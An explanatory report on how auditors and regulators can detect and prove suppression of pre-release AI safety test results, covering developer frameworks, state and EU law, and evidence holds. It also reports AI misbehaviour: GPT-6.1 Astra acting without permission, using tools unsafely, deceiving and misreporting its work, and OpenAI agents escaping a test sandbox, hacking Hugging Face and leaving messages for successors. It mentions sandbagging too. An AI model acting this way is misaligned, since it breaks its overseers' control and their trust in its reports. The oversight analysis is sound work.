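# Detecting the suppression of internal safety evaluations before an AI model is released

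## How safety tests feed a release decision, and what counts as suppressing one

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure how well a model does its intended work. Others check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users or acts without permission. An internal safety evaluation is a test that a developer runs, or pays for, to learn whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely. Senior staff read the results and decide whether to release the model. The public later reads a shorter account, which is usually the only source outsiders have, so they depend on honest reporting inside the company.

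Suppression means knowingly keeping a material evaluation result from someone entitled to it. An auditor looking for suppression first needs to know how a result normally reaches the people entitled to it, because each form of suppression interrupts that process at a particular step.

### What the tests measure

By December 2025, twelve developers had each published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the developer tests for and what results require action. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threats listed were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some developers add others, such as a model copying itself across servers or manipulating people on a large scale.

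A typical automated evaluation gives the model a set of tasks and counts the successes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff set "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model has reached one of two dangerous levels of capability. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" means that it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

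Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI aims to test with the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and even then it treats a single result as a lower bound. The same model can produce a reassuring score or an alarming one depending on how hard the testers try, so weak elicitation is an easy way to bury a problem. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies. (A model may also underperform in tests of its own accord, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. That spoils the evidence, but it isn't suppression unless a person knew and kept quiet.)

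### From run to system card

A run is one execution of an evaluation on one checkpoint with one set of settings. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer proposes to release, together with its safeguards. Each run produces a raw log, the machine record of settings, inputs, outputs, scores and times. An analyst reads the log and writes a summary, and someone assembles the summaries into a decision memo for the people who decide on the release. After the decision, the developer publishes a system card (also called a model card), the public report on the tests and safeguards. Each step leaves out detail, and thousands of lines of log may end up as one row in a table. A careful developer also keeps an evaluation register, its own list of the evaluations it planned and ran.

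OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on who handles the later steps. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) issued in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Staff compile a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report where the model needs one | Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report |
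| Review | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends what to do | Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods; trusted outsiders usually comment too |
| Decision | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| Oversight | The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information; the board can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback |
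| Publication | System card at launch | System card at launch; public Risk Report every three to six months |

Outsiders have more trouble identifying who was responsible for the first two steps, running a test and logging it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI disputed this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Whichever account is right, an investigator should ask for the names of the people who ran each test, because an organisation chart won't show them.

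The two companies' documents also don't match one to one. OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report together come closest to a decision memo. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Anthropic's Risk Report covers all its publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic doesn't guarantee complete information after that date, so a test result can be missing from the latest Risk Report because it came too late. For a particular release, the better documents to check are the system card and the separate risk analysis that Anthropic commits to publishing when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

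Frameworks also change often enough that an auditor could check a release decision against the wrong version, rather than the one in force that day. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own.

### Material, entitled, knowing

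A missing result counts as suppression if it was material, someone was entitled to it, and somebody knowingly withheld it.

A result is material if it could change a reasonable reader's view of the risk or of the release decision. Anthropic applies something close to this test to its own redactions. It counts a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" when the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version couldn't judge whether to agree with the report. The company's own leaders and overseers decide whether a report meets this definition, though at least 200 employees receive the full report and can object. An outside review is required only if a significantly redacted report also covers a "highly capable" model, a condition that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as "a very high bar". Any developer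 could still use Anthropic's wording to define materiality.

OpenAI's wording is narrower in one respect. Besides its evaluations for each tracked risk, the company commits to publishing only other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". Many results are material without being decisive. For example, a score just under a threshold wouldn't stop a release, but readers could see from it how close the model came to that threshold.

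Entitlement to test results can come from a legal duty to disclose, a contract, the developer's own framework, or a person's job. A board committee that oversees release decisions has a claim to the results even if no document lists them individually. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The public has a weaker claim, because OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. A journalist has no such claim to the raw logs, so a developer that refuses to hand them over is not suppressing them.

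The last requirement is that someone knew of the result and understood it well enough to see that it mattered. An analyst who never opened a log, or who lost a table row while copying, was careless. The omission becomes suppression once somebody notices it and deliberately leaves it uncorrected. That person need not be senior. A team leader who drops a bad result from the summary has suppressed it, even if the chief executive then acts on the summary in good faith.

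### The forms it takes

An invented release makes the forms easier to see. Northmoor, an invented developer, wants to release an invented model called Larch. Northmoor's evaluation register lists 12 evaluations. One is a cyberattack test of 50 tasks, for which the company has set 20 solved tasks (40%) as the score that signals danger. Checkpoint 7, the release candidate, solves 23 of the 50, or 46%. Checkpoint 6, an earlier version, had solved 14, or 28%. Northmoor's staff could make the 23 disappear in several ways:

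- They shelve the finished test. The raw log exists, but nobody writes the summary, and the decision memo covers 11 evaluations. (Developers also shelve tests for innocent reasons.)
- They stop the test once it looks bad. After 20 tasks the model has solved 11, someone ends the run, and no final score ever exists to report.
- They omit the result from the decision memo, or include it there and omit it from the system card.
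- They swap in something weaker. The memo gives checkpoint 6's 14 out of 50 as Larch's score, or staff test checkpoint 7 again without its tools and report that score.
- They alter the score. Someone reclassifies five of the 23 successes as failures, which leaves 18, or 36%, safely under the line.
- They destroy the record, so that anyone who later doubts the memo has nothing to compare it with.

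The swap is probably the hardest to recognise, because every number in the memo can be accurate. Checkpoint 6 did solve 14 tasks, but the memo falsely implies that this figure describes the model on offer. Developers also rely on older results openly. OpenAI's general position is that a model it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. The Northmoor case is suppression because the staff already had a newer and worse result.

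### What people mistake for suppression

A developer that never runs a test has no result to withhold. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluations before it. That may be a poor choice, but OpenAI has disclosed it. If a developer instead cancels a planned evaluation because a pilot run went badly, it is hiding the pilot's result.

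A developer may also run a test in too little time or with too little effort. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in a review of its first year under its policy that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It had disclosed the weakness in an internal report and judged the risk of substantially underestimating the model to be low. Readers can question that judgement only because the company made the shortfall public. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A rushed test becomes suppression when people who know it was rushed present the score as the result of a full effort.

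The third thing confused with suppression is a release that goes ahead despite a bad result that everyone saw. OpenAI's chief executive may accept the remaining risk and may decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot block a launch. OpenAI disclosed a bad result for GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model in September 2026. Its post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that evaluations over the previous few days had led the company to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical level after further tests and stated that the model needed stronger safeguards before release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.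 A critic who thinks OpenAI should have held the model back can therefore cite both the finding and the rule.

### Keeping a result from the decision-makers, or from the public

If staff keep a result from the people who decide, the decision is unsound. The chief executive underestimates the risk, and the review group and the board committee check the decision against the same faulty memo. It is hard to think of a good reason for this. Trade secrets and dangerous technical details justify limiting how many people see a result, but not hiding its significance from the person who has to accept the risk.

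Withholding a result from the public still leaves the people deciding on release informed, and there can be good reasons for it. Anthropic allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen is an obvious candidate. So an auditor has to ask how much the public was entitled to see and whether readers could tell that something was missing. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* permits redacting or summarising where necessary but doesn't promise to mark each cut, which makes an honest redaction at OpenAI harder to distinguish from a silent omission.

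The difference also affects who could be responsible. If the result of 23 out of 50 appears in the memo from the invented Northmoor example but not in the system card, the decision-makers knew of it, and one of them may have ordered the omission. If the memo omits it too, the first people to suspect are those who handled the result between the raw log and the memo. There can also be an intermediate case, in which a chief executive reads a result and keeps it from the board. The board has then been deceived, even though it has the power to reverse the decision.

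### A model shelved because of its results

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to launch in October. Headlines called the model "shelved". In this case the test results reached the people who decide on releases, and OpenAI stopped the release. When staff shelve a test instead of a model, the results don't reach those people and the release goes ahead.

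In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it tells the user about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report, adds that in some tests the model carried on without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

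The tests also found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope. A memo that reported only the laziness result would have been true, but it would have made the model look better to the decision-makers than the full results did. The failures also fell outside the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks with formal thresholds, so an auditor who collected only the threshold tests would have missed the results that determined the release decision.

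The case is limited evidence of how OpenAI handles bad results in general. It rests on a company statement and press reports, and the accounts by CBS News, Mint and Rai contain no scores, thresholds or numbers of runs. Outsiders can see that the company acted on bad results, but not how far short the model fell or whether other tests had worse results.

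## What developers must record and disclose

Leaving a test out of a system card is improper only if some law, contract or promise entitled readers to see it. For a model released in December 2026, the main legal duties come from California and the European Union. New York's and Illinois' laws begin to apply on 1 January 2027. An auditor who examines a December release the following spring still has to use the rules that applied on the release date.

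### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties concerning safety tests apply only to large frontier developers.

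Those duties cover "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of property damage. The risk must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helps a human hacker write an attack isn't acting without oversight, so a developer could argue that a test of such help falls outside the statute.

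SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer conducted under its own safety framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can meet these requirements by including all this information in a system card.

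A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties for use. Giving the model to an outside tester doesn't count. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release. A second duty can still apply if a developer's own staff use an unreleased model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law.

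Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include deaths and injuries from models that are stolen or out of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A bad test score isn't normally an incident, and neither is deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

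The most useful provision for an inquiry into suppression is probably the ban on materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large frontier developers also may not make them about compliance with their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to formal reports, so a blog post or an interview could violate it. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

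It is less clear whose good faith counts, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to attribute knowledge inside a company. In the invented Northmoor example, suppose that a team leader removes the score of 23 out of 50 from the decision memo. A communications officer who believes the memo then writes in Larch's system card that the model stayed below the danger line. The officer thought this was true, but the team leader knew it was false, and a court might have to decide whose knowledge to attribute to Northmoor.

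A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be liable. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### Lawful redaction and what it leaves behind

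Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

OpenAI's own policy doesn't promise to mark each cut, but the company now has to describe its redactions in any document it publishes to comply with SB 53. Northmoor could lawfully report that Larch solved 23 of 50 tasks and leave out the details of the software flaws it exploited, with a note explaining that those details would help attackers. Removing the score would be harder to justify, since the score alone would help an attacker very little.

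A redaction comes with a description of what was removed, but a developer that condenses ten pages into one paragraph doesn't have to list what it dropped. A developer that wanted to hide a result would therefore have little reason to redact it, because it could leave the result out of a summary instead.

The retention rule has the same limit. It covers only information that the developer cut from a published document, not raw logs, drafts of the decision memo or a score that never reached the system card. It also doesn't specify when the five years begin. Northmoor could delete the cyber test log under a routine schedule without breaking this rule, although separate law on destroying evidence might forbid it.

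### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed a different version in December 2025 and then, in March 2026, signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers. The amended text closely follows SB 53, with the same size thresholds, transparency report, ban on misleading statements and exception to that ban, and rules on redaction and five-year retention. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

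The differences mostly make the RAISE Act stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements that further safety and transparency. That office could in principle require developers to publish a list of their evaluations without a new statute.

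Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. In 2027, transparency reports must therefore summarise the assessments that a developer conducted under a framework Illinois doesn't yet require, though in practice the large companies already need one for California.

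SB 315 repeats much of its predecessors, with New York's penalties and a 72-hour incident rule, and requires developers to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format. Its main addition is that, from 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the outcome.

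The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. However, SB 315 exempts unredacted reports that reach the state from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected that some might.

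How much an auditor could learn about suppression depends on how they interpret their task. They must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section, including its duty to summarise results and its ban on misleading statements. An auditor could fairly conclude that checking a summary requires reading the raw logs behind it. The developer could reply that logs from tests outside its framework aren't reasonably necessary, and the Act provides no procedure for settling the dispute.

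### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

European law gives regulators more of the underlying evidence than the American state laws do, but it gives the public less. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, whatever its revenue. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

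Under Articles 53 and 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, conduct and document adversarial tests, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also keep technical documentation up to date, which under Annex XI includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results. The provider gives this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

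The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out routine tasks for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while companies that don't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must demonstrate it by other means. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

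In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and documents its analysis. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps investigators because the developer can't pick only flattering ones. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the chapter, with results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The public may receive a summarised Model Report, but only insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

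Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through the developer's interface or source code. Article 101 allows it to fine a company that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in answer to a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American statutes punish misleading statements and deficient reports, but have no comparable penalty for an incomplete answer to a regulator's question about tests.

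### Does any rule require a full list of tests?

None of these laws requires a developer to publish every evaluation it ran, or to give regulators a complete list unprompted. The wording of SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied, limits the duty to summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. An assessment can also cover many evaluations, so a company might combine a dozen evaluations and several hundred runs into one assessment of cyber risk and summarise it in a paragraph.

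Suppose that Northmoor meets SB 53's size thresholds and that Larch's system card describes only 11 of the 12 evaluations in the company's register, leaving out the cyber test. Whether this breaks the law depends on facts that the card doesn't reveal:

- If Northmoor's framework names that test as part of its assessment of catastrophic cyber risk, the card fails to summarise a required result, and Northmoor has probably broken its own framework as well.
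- If the test was an experiment outside the framework and the card doesn't discuss cyberattacks at all, the omission may well be lawful in California.
- If the card adds that testing "found no dangerous cyber capability", the same omission makes that sentence misleading. Giving checkpoint 6's 14 out of 50 as Larch's score would be misleading too.
- If staff stopped the run after 20 tasks, with 11 solved, a card could truthfully claim that no completed evaluation reached the danger line. A court would have to decide whether a literally true sentence had misled its readers about a material risk.

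The European documentation duty comes closest to requiring a complete record, because it covers each evaluation under the Code and the AI Office can ask for more. But its coverage still depends on which tests the developer considers part of its risk assessment. An informal test that one engineer ran over a weekend might not qualify, even if its score was worrying.

An auditor can't infer a breach just because a register has 12 entries and a system card has 11. Even if Northmoor can lawfully leave a result out of what it publishes, the omission can still be suppression if staff also kept the result from the chief executive. SB 53 can cover this internal concealment indirectly, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding on a release. If Northmoor's framework promises that leaders will see the results and staff withhold one,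 the company hasn't complied with its framework.

### When a broken promise becomes a legal violation

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, and a developer that ignored its own risked little more than criticism. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face the civil penalty. They can still weaken the framework, and have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. For up to a month, then, the version on a developer's website may not be the one its staff are following, so an auditor should ask for the internal approval date as well as the publication date. A promise made only in another policy isn't directly enforceable through the civil penalty, so it also matters which document the developer treats as its framework under the statute.

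President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that skipped its audit and said nothing would break no law, but it could be liable if it falsely told the public that the audit had taken place.

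Consumer-protection law is the usual route for that kind of claim, and states have used it against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026. The state's attorney general said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT and deceived its users, as Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Of the public cases, this one comes closest to alleging suppressed tests, though a warning from staff isn't necessarily an evaluation result.

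California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how the company conducted its tests. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the attacks. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the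 Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. No court has ruled on the claims. News reports by Reuters, CBS News and the Associated Press, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), describe claims under general consumer and nuisance law and don't mention SB 53, so they don't show how a court would interpret that law's phrase "materially false or misleading".

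Investigations can also create a duty to disclose where none existed. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California's followed with a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A company that could lawfully keep a raw log from the public must produce it, or contest the demand in court, once a valid subpoena covers it. The Los Angeles Times reports that California's lawyers complain OpenAI hasn't answered their detailed questions, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

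New York and Illinois expressly bar private citizens from suing under these acts. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the state has no equally explicit bar on private suits. California also allows certain employees to sue over retaliation.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could replace the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. Lawmakers proposed a clause in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws, and 36 state attorneys general opposed it in November 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The following month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state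 statute. Reuters reported in mid-November 2026 that federal legislators were still debating AI regulation, including a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

The state laws also allow for federal rules that do not pre-empt them. California and New York can let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard instead of their incident-reporting rules, but the developer would still have to summarise its test results. Illinois accepts a federal regime in place of its whole Act if that regime includes comparable independent audits.

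The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Disclosure of test results | What the developer must keep | Maximum penalty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Public summaries of framework assessments at release; summaries of internal-use risk to the state, normally every three months | Redacted information, five years | $1 million per violation | No list of tests; no duty to keep raw logs |
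| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Redacted information, five years | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California, unless the new office adds rules |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California, but machine-readable; redacted annual audit report | Redacted information, five years; full audit report, while a model is deployed plus five years | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No explicit state right to the full audit report; unclear whether auditors can see every log |
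| EU AI Act, in force | Evaluation results to the AI Office on request | Current technical documentation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The office has to ask; the public sees little |
| EU Code of Practice, signatories only | Model Report to the AI Office at release, with random samples | Descriptions and results of evaluations, ten years | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | Informal tests may fall outside it |
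| White House accord, signatories only | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | None | A false claim of compliance is actionable only under other laws |

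## Preserving the evidence and agreeing on access

Neither California's SB 53 nor the state laws modelled on it require a developer to keep the raw logs of its tests, so an investigator can't assume that the logs still exist. Chat systems often delete old messages automatically, and engineers clear out finished runs to free storage. An inquiry therefore starts with a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records because someone expects an investigation or a lawsuit. The investigator and the developer negotiate what the investigator may see after the hold is in place, because those negotiations can take weeks and records could be deleted in the meantime.

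### Stopping deletion

A program that erases logs after 90 days will go on erasing them until an engineer switches it off, even if a lawyer has told every employee to keep their messages.

Suppose that in spring 2027 a board member at Northmoor, the invented developer, hears that Larch's system card left out a cyber test, and the board hires an auditor. The auditor can't order a hold, so she asks Northmoor's chief lawyer to issue one. The lawyer should have technical staff suspend automatic deletion and copy the relevant chat channels and shared folders before notifying the evaluation team, because an earlier notice would give anyone with something to hide a few hours' warning. Someone should also list what was already missing when the hold began, so that people can later tell whether a log went missing before or after it.

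The date of the copy matters too, as OpenAI's July 2026 hack of Hugging Face showed. The AI agents involved had left one another messages in a software cache. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on a copy of the messages that OpenAI made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the cache, and could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

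OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred researchers from using it. That may have been prudent, but the investigators then couldn't run it to check their explanations. A hold on test records should therefore also cover whatever staff would need to repeat the test.

### The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI

On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman about the hack. They asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, listing eleven categories as examples, and warned of sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to preserve. The letter made it much harder for OpenAI to claim later that it hadn't expected an investigation. But it was a request, not a subpoena, and didn't entitle the states to read anything.

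Seven of the eleven categories mainly concern the hack and similar misbehaviour. They cover the intrusion, OpenAI's discovery of it, the company's internal reviews and public statements, the models' use of exposed passwords, earlier break-ins, notes that models had left for future versions of themselves, and the staff who knew about any of these matters. The other four reach further into testing:

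- Category 3 covers everything about the unreleased model involved in the hack, which would include its results on any safety test.
- Category 6 covers current and past evaluations that prompt OpenAI's models to attempt advanced hacking. It applies to every OpenAI model, so it would protect the raw log of a cyber test that a system card had left out.
- Category 9 covers policies, procedures and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe. A rule about isolating a test from the internet clearly falls within it, but a rule about which results must reach the chief executive may not.
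- Category 10 covers concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards for testing. An engineer's warning that a test environment leaks is included. An engineer's complaint that a score is missing from the decision memo arguably isn't.

Records of a biology test on a model unrelated to the hack would fall outside all eleven items on the attorneys general's list, although the general request for "potentially relevant" material might still cover them. The list's scope makes sense because the attorneys general were investigating a break-in, but an investigator who copied it for a suppression inquiry would leave most of the important records unprotected.

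The letter also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for whistleblowing, and asked the company to stop its advanced hacking evaluations until it had shown it could run them safely. Such a pause would also mean no new results about a dangerous capability, so an auditor who finds a gap in a developer's cyber tests should check whether an outside body had asked for one. OpenAI evidently didn't stop all such work, since it went on testing GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities in August.

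### What a suppression inquiry would add

A hold for the invented Northmoor case could list the following records:

1. The raw log of every run on any version of Larch, including runs that staff stopped, repeated or marked as invalid, with the settings, task files and scoring code.
2. Every version of the evaluation register, the decision memo and the system card, with comments, editing history and the names of the people who received each version.
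3. Messages about Larch's evaluations in email, workplace chat and meeting transcripts, and on personal phones, including messages set to disappear.
4. Deletion schedules, logs of automatic and manual deletions, requests to delete or move files, and any backups.
5. Checkpoints 6 and 7, in a form that staff can still run, with the tools that the model had in each test.
6. Correspondence with outside testers, including draft reports.

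The first item would reveal a run that someone ended after 20 tasks because the model had already solved 11. The second could show when someone removed the score of 23 out of 50 from the memo. If one draft describes 12 evaluations and the next describes 11, the auditor can focus on the people who had the file between the two drafts. If a log has been deleted, the deletion records may still show that it existed and who removed it. Northmoor may have no right to search an employee's own phone, but it can instruct the employee to keep the messages on it.

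It makes sense to preserve many more files than anyone expects to read. Keeping a file takes up some of the developer's storage but discloses nothing. If the hold is narrow, a file outside it may be gone before anyone realizes it matters.

### Who can demand what

The four kinds of investigator in the table differ mainly in whether they can compel a developer to cooperate and how closely they can observe its work.

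| Investigator | Source of authority | What they can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | A contract, and from 2028 Illinois' SB 315 for the annual audit | Whatever the contract lists; under SB 315, "reasonably necessary" materials | Outside a statutory audit, the client can narrow the scope or end the work |
| Embedded evaluator | An agreement with the developer | Systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would see them | The developer can withdraw its consent |
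| State attorney general | State law, especially consumer protection | Documents and testimony by subpoena, which a court can enforce | The company can contest the subpoena, and the office has to know what to ask for |
| Committee of Congress | Congress's power to investigate for the purpose of making laws | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Enforcement is slow and needs political support |

A letter from an individual member of Congress is only a request, but attorneys general can follow their letters with subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general signed the August letter and subpoenaed OpenAI the same month.

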